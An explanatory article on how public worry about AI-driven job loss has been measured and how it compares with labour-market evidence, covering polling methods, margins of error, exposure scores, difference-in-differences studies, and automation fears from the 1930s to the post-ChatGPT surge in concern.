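# Public worry about AI and jobs before the losses: polls, media coverage and labour-market evidence

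## How worry about AI and its effects on jobs are measured

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs is the belief, common in surveys across many countries, that AI will leave fewer people in work. Similar fears about machines date back to at least the 1930s. They grew again after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). Economists have since searched employment records for displacement, meaning people losing jobs or not being hired because a machine does the work. Pollsters and economists mostly work separately, so finding out how far worry outpaced displacement requires comparing their results.

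Anticipatory concern is worry about a harm that has not yet happened to the person, or that nobody can yet measure in the population. A realised effect is a change in jobs, hiring, pay or unemployment that appears in data and can plausibly be attributed to AI. A translator who still has all her clients but expects to lose them feels anticipatory concern. If the clients then switch to machine translation, she has been harmed, but one translator's loss is too small to show up in national statistics.

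### Four kinds of survey question

The broadest polls measure people's general mood about AI, which is a poor stand-in for worry about jobs. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 52% chose "more concerned than excited". The question doesn't mention work, and people have plenty of other reasons to pick that answer. In *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high for their main reason. Only 9% gave job loss, compared with 27% who gave the erosion of human abilities and connections and 18% who gave damage to the accuracy of information. Asking only for the main reason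 can miss worry about jobs, since somebody who named fake videos may fear for jobs as well, and McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, note that job loss was among the top reasons for concern in 2021.

Pew's forecast question is closer to the subject. It asks whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% said fewer. Because the question is about the whole country, a retired person or a nurse who feels perfectly safe can consistently give that answer. Someone who expects fewer jobs also may not mind. Employment figures for 2026 cannot prove the forecast wrong, because it runs to 2046.

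The longest American series on personal threat comes from the polling company Gallup, which asks employed adults whether they worry about various things "happening to you, personally, in the near future". One item is "That your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023). The share who worry about this reached 27% in August 2026, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). The item does not mention AI, so a warehouse worker worried about robots counts the same as a copywriter worried about ChatGPT.

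Surveys can also ask workers whether they have lost a job to AI. In July and August 2026, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI", with the automation of a previous job's tasks given as an example. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026). Dixon acknowledges that workers often cannot know why they lost a job, and that the respondents had signed themselves up to an online panel, which may make them unlike workers picked at random. He also notes that everyone in the sample had a job, so the survey missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work.

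### Why the answers do not make one number

The personal–societal gap is the difference between the share of people who expect AI to eliminate jobs in general and the share who fear for their own. Pew's 71% and Gallup's 27% differ by 44 points, partly because of how people see themselves compared with everyone else and partly because the surveys differ. Pew asked all adults about AI over the next 20 years, while Gallup asked only workers about any technology in the near future. A better measure would ask the same people both questions, about the same technology and over the same period.

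Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Some of the gap between this figure and Dixon's 3% may be exaggeration, but the 27% also includes respondents who only know someone who lost a job. If 3% of people had lost a job to AI, the losses were scattered at random, and each respondent knew ten other people well enough to have heard, the chance that at least one of those eleven people had lost a job would be 1 − 0.97¹¹, or about 28%. Real losses cluster by trade and town, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that many people can know someone who lost a job to AI even when the rate of such losses is low.

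Other changes of wording move the result just as much:

- Ask about the household and the share goes up. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) gives 53% who feared that AI could put them or someone they live with out of work.
- Ask what is likely instead of what is worrying and it goes down. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* cites a Gallup poll in which 18% of employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years. People can worry about things they think improbable, as anyone who dislikes flying knows.
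- Ask only people who have lost a job and the base shrinks to almost nothing. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* covers a 2025 survey in which 13% of recent job losers said AI had played a part. That is 13% of 139 people, about 18 individuals, and nobody should read it as 13% of Americans.

The safest comparison is between answers to the same question from the same kind of people at different dates. Even then, small differences in wording matter. Pew's 2021 question about how people felt about AI used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which Pew later shortened, and Gallup's 2017 question covered jobs becoming "obsolete or unnecessary", a slightly broader category.

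### Margin of error, with one case worked through

A second sample drawn on the same day would give a slightly different answer. The margin of error describes how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true value because of this chance variation. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that with a margin of 3 points at the 95% confidence level, 95 out of 100 repeats of a survey should land within 3 points of the true value.

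Take Pew's mood question, on which "more concerned than excited" went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of 1.8 points. Since 2 is more than 1.8, it is easy to conclude that concern rose. That is a mistake, because the 2025 figure can be off too. That survey had 5,023 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points. When two samples are independent, the margin on the change between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

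√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.80 ≈ 2.4 points

The estimated change is a rise of 2 points, give or take 2.4, or a range from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 4.4. The two polls therefore do not establish whether concern rose or stayed the same, since no change and a rise of 4 points fit them equally well.

This calculation is approximate. Pew rounds its percentages, so the gap between the samples could be from about 1 to about 3 points. Both samples also came from the same standing panel, which would narrow the margin of error somewhat if many people answered both times. With a result this close, it is best to leave open whether opinion changed. The longer series helps more than refining the formula would. Its four readings from 2023 to 2026 are 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%, which looks flat apart from small fluctuations.

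The share of people answering "fewer jobs" to Pew's forecast question rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Even if the 2024 margin of error had been as wide as 3 points, the margin on the change would be about 3.5, well below the 7-point rise. Gallup's measure of personal threat also rose by 7 points, from 20% to 27% in the year to August 2026, but its sample is much smaller. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of up to 6 points for its 507 workers. That maximum applies to answers near 50%, and the margin for shares of 20% to 27% is closer to 5. If the 2025 sample was about as large, the margin on the change is roughly 7 points, about the same as the rise itself. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reported an earlier rise of the same size, from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, as statistically significant. The overall rise from 15% to 27% is clear, even though the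 latest increase may be doubtful.

Poll results for a subgroup, such as one age group, are less reliable than the result for the full sample. Pew estimates that a subgroup of 160 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

These calculations don't account for people who never answer. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 86% among the panel members sampled in June 2026, but only 3% once the count includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pollsters weight their results so that age, education and other traits match the population, but they cannot weight for willingness to take surveys.

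### Exposure scores

Employment records show how many people work as bookkeepers, but not why the number changed. Researchers looking for an effect of AI therefore start by identifying the occupations they expect it to affect. To do this they use a score called exposure, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of that work people already use AI for.

A typical exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could substantially help with, as judged by annotators, who may be people or language models. A bookkeeper with 12 such tasks out of 20 would score 0.6, and a roofer with one out of 20 would score 0.05. Researchers then rank all occupations by score and compare the top of the list with the bottom. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the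 least exposed fifth.

A high score means that AI could do many of a job's tasks, not that the job will be lost. The bookkeeper with a score of 0.6 could be dismissed, or she could do the other eight tasks better and get a raise. Her employer may not have bought any AI. Revelio Labs describes its own score as a measure of potential rather than realised automation. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) similarly distinguishes annotators' estimates of what AI could do from tests such as the Remote Labor Index, which measure what systems can demonstrably do.

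*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares five sets of AI exposure scores with figures on actual use from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, across 756 groups of occupations. The correlations run from 0.60 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that each set of scores shares between a little over a third and a little under half of its variation with the usage figures. The scores identify broadly the right occupations but misplace a good many. Anthropic's figures are also an imperfect benchmark, since they cover only one company's users. When two employment studies disagree, one of the first things to check is whether they classed the same jobs as exposed.

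### Difference-in-differences

After sorting the occupations, researchers most often estimate an effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. In an invented example, there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 other jobs in 2022, and by 2025 the exposed jobs have fallen to 96 while the others have grown to 104.

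| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Estimated effect | | | −4 − (+4) = −8 |

Exposed jobs fell by 4, but the method estimates that AI reduced them by 8. It assumes that without AI they would have grown to 104, as the other jobs did, but they fell to 96 instead.

The method depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have moved together, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Suppose the exposed jobs had already been falling behind the others by 5 in every earlier three-year period. Then a gap of 5 would have been expected without AI, and AI can account for only 3 of the 8. In a real example from Revelio Labs, firms that adopted AI increased their headcount 27% more than firms that did not, but the adopters had already been growing faster before they adopted. Some of the 27% is therefore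 due to whatever was already making them grow faster.

Researchers test the assumption by plotting the data for the years before the change. If the two lines ran parallel until 2022 and then diverged, the estimate is more credible. This doesn't prove that AI caused the divergence, because a rise in interest rates at about the same time that hit software firms harder than hospitals would produce the same pattern.

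The estimate is also relative to the other group, which news reports often omit. In the example, the estimated effect on exposed jobs is minus 8, even though there were 200 jobs in total in both 2022 and 2025. The estimate may even overstate the damage. If two people pushed out of exposed jobs found work in the other group, the method counted them twice, once as a fall in exposed jobs and once as a rise in the other group.

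Employers' expectations are a further complication. Revelio Labs points out that firms may cut back hiring before they deploy any AI, because of what they think it will soon do. For applicants who do not get those jobs, the effect on hiring is already real, even though AI has not yet done any of the work.

### When concern counts as coming first

Showing that concern came before harm requires a date when concern was already high and no effect on jobs could be detected. A poll showing great worry in 2026 cannot settle the order if hiring had begun to fall two years earlier, because some respondents may have been reacting to the decline. Harm should be dated from when an effect begins in the data, so if a study published in 2025 finds a decline that began in 2023, the relevant date is 2023. A claim that concern came first may then need to be narrowed, even if it looked safe when the polls came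 out.

Employment data can miss real effects of AI on jobs, especially if they are small, recent or confined to one age group. For example, if the number of workers in an occupation of one million normally varies by 20,000 a year, the loss of 10,000 jobs to AI would be serious for those workers but undetectable in the total. Passing the test therefore means that concern came before measurable harm in the population, even though some people had already been harmed. An illustrator who had lost commissions to an image generator, for instance, would have been worried about something that had already happened to her.

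Passing this test does not make the worried people wrong, because steady employment today is only weak evidence against a forecast of fewer jobs in 20 years.

People also worry about AI harms other than job loss, some of which have already happened. Among the people in Pew's 2025 survey who rated AI's risks as high, 11% gave as their main reason the difficulty of telling what is real, including deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Deepfakes were already in circulation, so that worry was at least partly about the present. Another 9% named AI taking over, which had not happened, and the same share named job loss. People with either of these other worries could have answered "more concerned than excited", so the forecast and personal-threat questions are better evidence than the mood question of whether worry about jobs came before job losses.

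## Fears of automation before ChatGPT, 1930 to 2020

### Keynes and the Depression

In 1930, as unemployment rose across the industrial world, the British economist John Maynard Keynes told readers of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) that they would soon hear a great deal about "technological unemployment". He meant the unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

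Keynes had first written the essay as lectures in 1928, after a bad decade for the British economy. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) observe in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that worries about machines have often surfaced when growth was weak, and the 1930s fit that pattern. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague forecast that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them, until age and death removed the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines and blamed a price system that was failing to create new jobs.

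Lonigan was closer to the truth. By the end of the Korean War in 1953, US unemployment was only about 3%, and Clague was running the government's labour statistics. Unemployment in the 1930s was real and widespread, but many of the people who worried about it misjudged its cause. Their fear was therefore only partly about future job losses, and it also shows how readily people blame machines for a slump.

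Machines did reduce the work each person did, though much of the reduction came as shorter hours. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that a worker in the industrialised West worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. The later figure averages 29 hours a week over 52 weeks, about twice what Keynes expected for 2030.

### The American automation scare of the 1960s

US unemployment crept up again after the Korean War, and by the early 1960s many Americans blamed automation. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes at length from "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 TIME magazine story. The job experts in the story feared that automation would stop the economy from creating enough new jobs. Offices had been hiring as factories cut jobs, but machines were now starting to do office work too. By the mid-1960s, the press and the public were in the grip of what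 the historian McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, calls an "automation panic".

Polls from the period are a weaker guide to how many people expected to lose work. In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed about 3,000 Americans for the best-known study of attitudes to computers, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He found two largely separate attitudes that the same person could easily hold: a belief that computers were useful tools, and an unease about "thinking machines" that might outdo people. Neither is a forecast about employment, so Lee's results cannot be compared with the 71% of Americans who told Pew in 2026 that AI would mean fewer jobs.

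In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. They were most concerned with "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.) They argued that cybernated factories could produce almost without limit but needed fewer and fewer workers. Since most people depended on a job for the income to buy what the economy produced, workers who lost their jobs could buy little. Other workers would then lose their jobs as well, and poverty would spread even though goods were plentiful. The signers wanted to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they had a job.

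As evidence, they cited official unemployment, which had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and estimated that 8 million people wanted work, against an official count of 4 million. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. They attributed only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 to private industry's own efforts. They expected no significant growth in private jobs in the coming years if cybernation spread through the service industries.

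Congress set up a commission on automation that August. Unemployment had already fallen to about 5.0%, and was 3.8% by the time the commission reported in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). The fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson, who dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two of the members were economists.

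In the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the members rejected the idea that the country was about to run out of work. They attributed the high unemployment after 1953 to weak demand, and explained it with simple arithmetic. To keep the unemployment rate steady, an economy's output has to grow at roughly this rate:

growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − decline in average hours

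If output per hour rises by 3% a year, the labour force grows by 1.5% and average hours fall by 0.5%, output must grow by 4% a year to stop unemployment rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it grew by 2.4% a year, and the commissioners calculated that an extra 0.4 points would have been enough to hold unemployment down. After 1960 growth averaged a little over 4.5%, helped from 1964 by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The memorandum's own productivity figures are evidence against its conclusion, because output per hour was rising fast in the early 1960s, so a pause in automation cannot explain why people were finding work.

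The commissioners also doubted that technological change had sped up as much as people felt. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Much of that acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%.

One of the memorandum's signers disputed the argument from demand in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He objected that the economy had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for those he said most needed them, the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission partly agreed. Its members wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that demand determines how many people are unemployed, while technology helps determine who they are. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954.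 Farm machinery had pushed many Black workers off the land and into cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have taken.

People in those groups had already suffered the losses that others feared from automation. The commissioners took these losses seriously enough to recommend an income floor for families and public jobs for the long-term unemployed, which was surprisingly close to what the memorandum's signers had asked for. Five members, including Reuther, still complained that the report lacked urgency.

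### Why total employment kept growing

Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet the share of Americans in paid work rose over the century. Anyone in 1900 who had foreseen only the decline in farm work would have predicted mass unemployment. Autor argues that journalists and experts tend to notice the tasks machines take over and to miss what happens to the tasks that remain.

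Most jobs combine several tasks, and doing one of them better can make the others more valuable. Autor illustrates this with a model in which a product fails if any step in making it fails. For example, if a product has two steps and each works half the time, a quarter of the products come out right. If a worker improves her step from 50% to 60%, that share rises from 25% to 30%. If a machine does the other step perfectly, the same improvement raises the share from 50% to 60%, which is twice the gain. The machine makes her skill more valuable, provided that it can't do her step too.

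Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. American banks went from about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but the number of urban branches grew by more than 40%, nearly offsetting the fall. Tellers also spent less time counting money and more time selling loans and credit cards. The example is only partly reassuring, because deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers still shrank as a share of all workers.

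People also spend the money that cheaper production saves them. Households now spend a smaller share of their income on food, which leaves more for restaurants, haircuts and medical care, where machines have replaced fewer people. Mokyr and colleagues add that new technology brings entirely new products and occupations, which nineteenth-century economists largely failed to foresee. The children of displaced handloom weavers, for example, could become telegraph operators.

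Factories still wiped out much of the weavers' trade within a generation after 1815. By many estimates, labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the Industrial Revolution's productivity gains. The mix of jobs can also get worse even when the total number does not fall. Autor shows that from 1980 to 2010 American employment grew in high-paid jobs and low-paid personal services, while skilled manual and clerical work lost ground.

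Forecasts of the end of work have a poor record. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years 2% of the world's workforce might be enough to produce everything people needed. Billions of people were still working in 2025, when the thirty years ended. But neither Autor nor Mokyr and colleagues treat this record as a guarantee that such forecasts will keep failing. Earlier machines replaced strength and dexterity, and Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that machines able to reason and make quick decisions would be different.

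### The telephone operators

Averages can hide a good deal of harm to some workers, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measure that harm unusually well in *Answering the Call of Automation*, a study of telephone operators. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the American network, replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches in one city after another. Feigenbaum and Gross used the differences in timing between cities to find out what happened to the women.

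Feigenbaum and Gross used a form of difference-in-differences. Lawrence and Lowell, two similar Massachusetts mill cities ten miles apart, switched to dial at different times, Lawrence in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939, so Lowell can serve as a comparison for Lawrence for just over 14 years. Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison across more than 2,800 towns and cities, 261 of which switched by 1940. They checked that employment, marriage and school enrolment among young women had been moving in parallel before the switch.

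After a city switched to mechanical telephone exchanges, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. AT&T's engineers had projected in 1917 that the equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. Their forecast covered one machine's effect on one task, and it was much more accurate than most forecasts about the future of work in general.

Because most women changed their surnames when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to find the same operators in successive censuses. Ten years after the 1920 or 1930 census, women who had been operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a reduction of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.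 Women who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

A smaller survey from the time, by the US Women's Bureau, gives some idea of the first year. Of the 78 displaced operators it traced in two cities, 18 were back at the telephone company, 33 were working elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a while and earned less than before.

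The next generation fared much better. A city's switch to dial immediately removed almost 2% of the jobs young women held there, and because turnover among operators was so high, it may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups. Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists, and others took lower-paid work in food service. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The limited pay data show no general fall in wages either.

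The findings may not generalise. Feigenbaum and Gross could trace only about one in six of the 1920 operators through genealogists' family trees. Women without descendants to research them are probably under-represented, although the results were weighted to correct for observable differences. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had cut demand, and a technology that took over many occupations at once would leave displaced workers fewer other jobs to move into. Even so, the study shows how a technology can do lasting damage to people already in a job without changing the employment rate of those who come after them.

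### How forecasters reached 47% and 9%

In the 2010s attention turned to computers that could learn from data. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their figure became the one most associated with the decade's worry about automation.

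Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from a group of machine-learning researchers. They then described every occupation using nine ratings from a US government database, covering abilities that computers lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in the study was automatable. They counted occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

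The 47% is therefore the share of jobs above a cut-off on an early measure of exposure to automation, not an estimate of how many people would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict whether employers would find the machines worth buying or how many new jobs might appear, and news reports often left this out.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). People with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, which puts every bookkeeper in the high-risk group. But in the survey Arntz and her colleagues used, in which workers described their own tasks, only about a quarter of bookkeepers did their jobs without teamwork or face-to-face contact. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with workers'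 tasks, and then gave each worker a score. With the same 70% cut-off, just 9% of American workers were at high risk, the same as the average across 21 countries.

In a 2017 follow-up paper, the three economists measured how much of the gap came from this one change. Scoring whole occupations in their data put 38% of US jobs at high risk, while scoring individual workers lowered the figure to 9%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how to count, rather than what computers could do. Both figures rest on the same 70 expert judgements from the early 2010s, so any errors in those judgements would affect both. The lower figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it excludes a worker who scores 60%, even though machines could take over much of her job.

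By February 2020, more than six years after the 47% estimate, US unemployment was 3.5%, about its lowest in half a century. This shows that people who read the estimate as a prediction of imminent mass job losses had been badly misled, but it doesn't refute a forecast about technical potential over ten or twenty years.

### Surveys of the public, 2012 to 2018

By this time pollsters were asking directly about robots and jobs. The European Commission's Eurobarometer, which interviews roughly 27,000 people across the European Union, asked whether they agreed that robots "steal people's jobs". In both 2012 and 2014, 70% agreed. In 2017, when the question covered "robots and artificial intelligence", 72% agreed. The wording is loaded, since anyone with a vague dislike of robots might agree that they "steal" jobs, but the answers can still be roughly compared over time. Agreement barely changed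 while EU unemployment fell from over 10% to about 8%, whereas in the 1930s and early 1960s fear of machines had grown alongside unemployment.

General feeling about robots followed a different course, with the share of Europeans who viewed them positively falling from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017. The 2017 question, however, again included AI. Many people evidently liked robots but also thought they eliminated jobs. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) reported a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents. Worry was likewise only one of four main themes in responses to AI, and the balance between the themes varied by country.

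American surveys from the same period let us compare what people expected for the country with what they expected for themselves. Pew asked about automation in 2015 and in 2017, when it published *Automation in Everyday Life*. Northeastern University and Gallup surveyed about 3,300 adults in late 2017 for *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018).

| Survey | Jobs in general | The respondent's own job |
|---|---|---|
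| Pew, 2015 | 65% expected robots and computers to do much of today's human work within 50 years | 80% of workers expected their own type of job to exist in its current form in 50 years |
| Eurobarometer, 2017 | 74% expected robots and AI to eliminate more jobs than they create | 44% of workers thought a robot or AI could do at least part of their job |
| Pew, 2017 | 72% were worried about a future in which machines do many human jobs | 30% thought it at least somewhat likely that machines would do most of their own job in their lifetime |
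| Northeastern–Gallup, 2018 | 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates | 23% of workers were worried about losing their job to it |

The four rows measure different gaps. The Northeastern–Gallup row, for example, compares a forecast with a worry. But the direction is the same in every row, so the personal–societal gap was already wide years before generative AI reached the public.

In Pew's 2015 survey, only 11% of workers were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job because their employer would replace them with machines or software, while 26% were as concerned about losing it because the company was badly run. Their greater concern about management seems reasonable, since bad management probably put more people out of work that year than robots did.

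In Pew's 2017 survey, 2% of adults said they had already lost a job because an employer replaced their position with a machine, robot or computer program, and 5% said they had lost pay or hours for that reason. Some reported both, so the combined share was 6%. In the same survey, 72% were worried about future automation, about twelve times the share who reported such losses.

The 2% is also a useful baseline for the AI era, because a small group of Americans was already blaming machines for lost jobs, rightly or wrongly, five years before ChatGPT. In Dixon's 2026 survey, about 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The two shares can't show a trend, because the surveys differ in sample, period and technology.

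### Three decades of coverage in The New York Times

Newspaper coverage may help explain why a fear spreads faster than the harm. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to rate how optimistic or pessimistic each passage mentioning AI was and to record the specific hopes and fears it raised, such as better healthcare or the loss of jobs. They then tracked how often each hope or fear appeared over time.

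Press discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009. It was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period, which does not fit the idea that journalists simply frightened their readers. In the later years, worries about AI's effect on work, ethics and losing control of AI all grew, as did hopes for healthcare and education.

Coverage was also growing, so a reader in 2016 would have come across the worry about jobs more often than a reader in 2006, even if most articles were positive. But Fast and Horvitz studied only one newspaper, which most Americans don't read. They called their subject public perception but had no data on what readers believed. Their trends also can't explain opinion in Europe, where about 70% already agreed in 2012 that robots steal jobs.

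### What industrial robots did to employment and wages

By the time of those surveys, car makers and other manufacturers had been installing industrial robots for decades. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated the robots' effect on the United States between 1990 and 2007.

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets. They calculated each market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots arrived and the number of robots each industry later adopted nationally, so an area full of car plants scored higher than one full of offices. They then compared changes in employment and pay between more and less exposed areas. American factories might have bought robots for reasons that also affected jobs, such as a boom or slump in their industry. To get around this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted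 American adoption from the adoption of robots by the same industries in Europe, which is more likely to reflect advances in the robots themselves.

One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8% in the affected area, compared with other areas. The national effect was smaller because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. Including those gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national fall of 0.2 points in the employment share and 0.42% in wages. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the national figures are also close to the total effect, roughly 400,000 jobs lost. The local estimates rely mainly on comparing places, while the national ones are less certain because they also depend on a model of how areas trade with each other.

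The result does not necessarily hold in other countries. In *German Robots* (2017), Wolfgang Dauth and three colleagues found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the harm fell on people who had not yet started work, whereas the American telephone companies had done the most harm to experienced operators.

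400,000 jobs is about 0.3% of national employment of well over 130 million, far less than most people had in mind when they told pollsters that machines were taking over. The losses occurred between 1990 and 2007, but Acemoglu and Restrepo did not publish their estimate until 2017. When 70% of Europeans agreed in 2012 that robots steal jobs, economists had not yet measured the jobs that some American factory towns had been losing to robots for two decades.

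## The rise in concern after ChatGPT, 2021 to 2024

The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed in the year before ChatGPT appeared, then rose sharply within eight months. Pew Research Center found that it was 37% in the first week of November 2021 and 38% from December 12 to 18, 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. By early August 2023 it was 52%.

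| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |

Pew used identical wording from December 2022 onwards, so a change in the question did not cause the 14-point jump. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 11,201 adults took part in August 2023, so the jump is also far too large to be chance.

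Much of the rise in concern seems to have come from people with mixed feelings. Between December and August, the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. These net changes don't show how individuals changed their minds. Some enthusiasts may have become ambivalent while a larger number of ambivalent people became mainly concerned. In McClain and Park's breakdown, concern rose by a similar amount at every age, from 13 points among adults under 30 to 16 among those aged 50 and over.

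### How much of the concern was about jobs

In 2021 Pew Research Center asked the 37% of adults who were mainly concerned about AI to explain why in their own words. Job loss was the most common reason, but only 19% of them mentioned it, or about 7% of all adults. *AI and Human Enhancement* lists privacy, surveillance and hacking next at 16%, then the loss of human connections and qualities at 12%. Another 8% thought AI might become too powerful, and the same share thought people would misuse it.

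Americans' views of automation depended on the task. In the same survey, 46% were at least somewhat excited about AI that could do repetitive tasks at work, and 26% were at least somewhat concerned. For AI that handles customer service calls, 27% were excited and 47% were concerned, perhaps because people pictured themselves as the caller. Concern about AI doing repetitive work was about three times as common among people with no more than a high school education (36%) as among those with postgraduate degrees (12%).

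Pew's December 2022 survey, taken before most people had heard much about ChatGPT, also asked about work. In results released the following April, 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on jobholders over the next 20 years, while 28% expected a major impact on themselves (UPI, 2023). Only 38% were mainly concerned about AI, so at least 24% expected a major impact on jobholders without being mainly concerned. Evidently many people thought the impact would be good or did not mind it.

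Pew has no figure from before ChatGPT for its question on whether AI will mean fewer jobs in the country, so the 64% who expected fewer jobs in August 2024 may have been a new high or about the same as two years earlier.

### Workers' fears for their own jobs

The share of workers who told Gallup they worried about jobs becoming obsolete was 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019, 15% in 2021 and 22% in August 2023. Almost all of the rise after 2021 came from college graduates, among whom the share rose from 8% to 20%. Among workers without a degree, it rose from 22% to 24%, according to Axios' *New office lingo* (2023).

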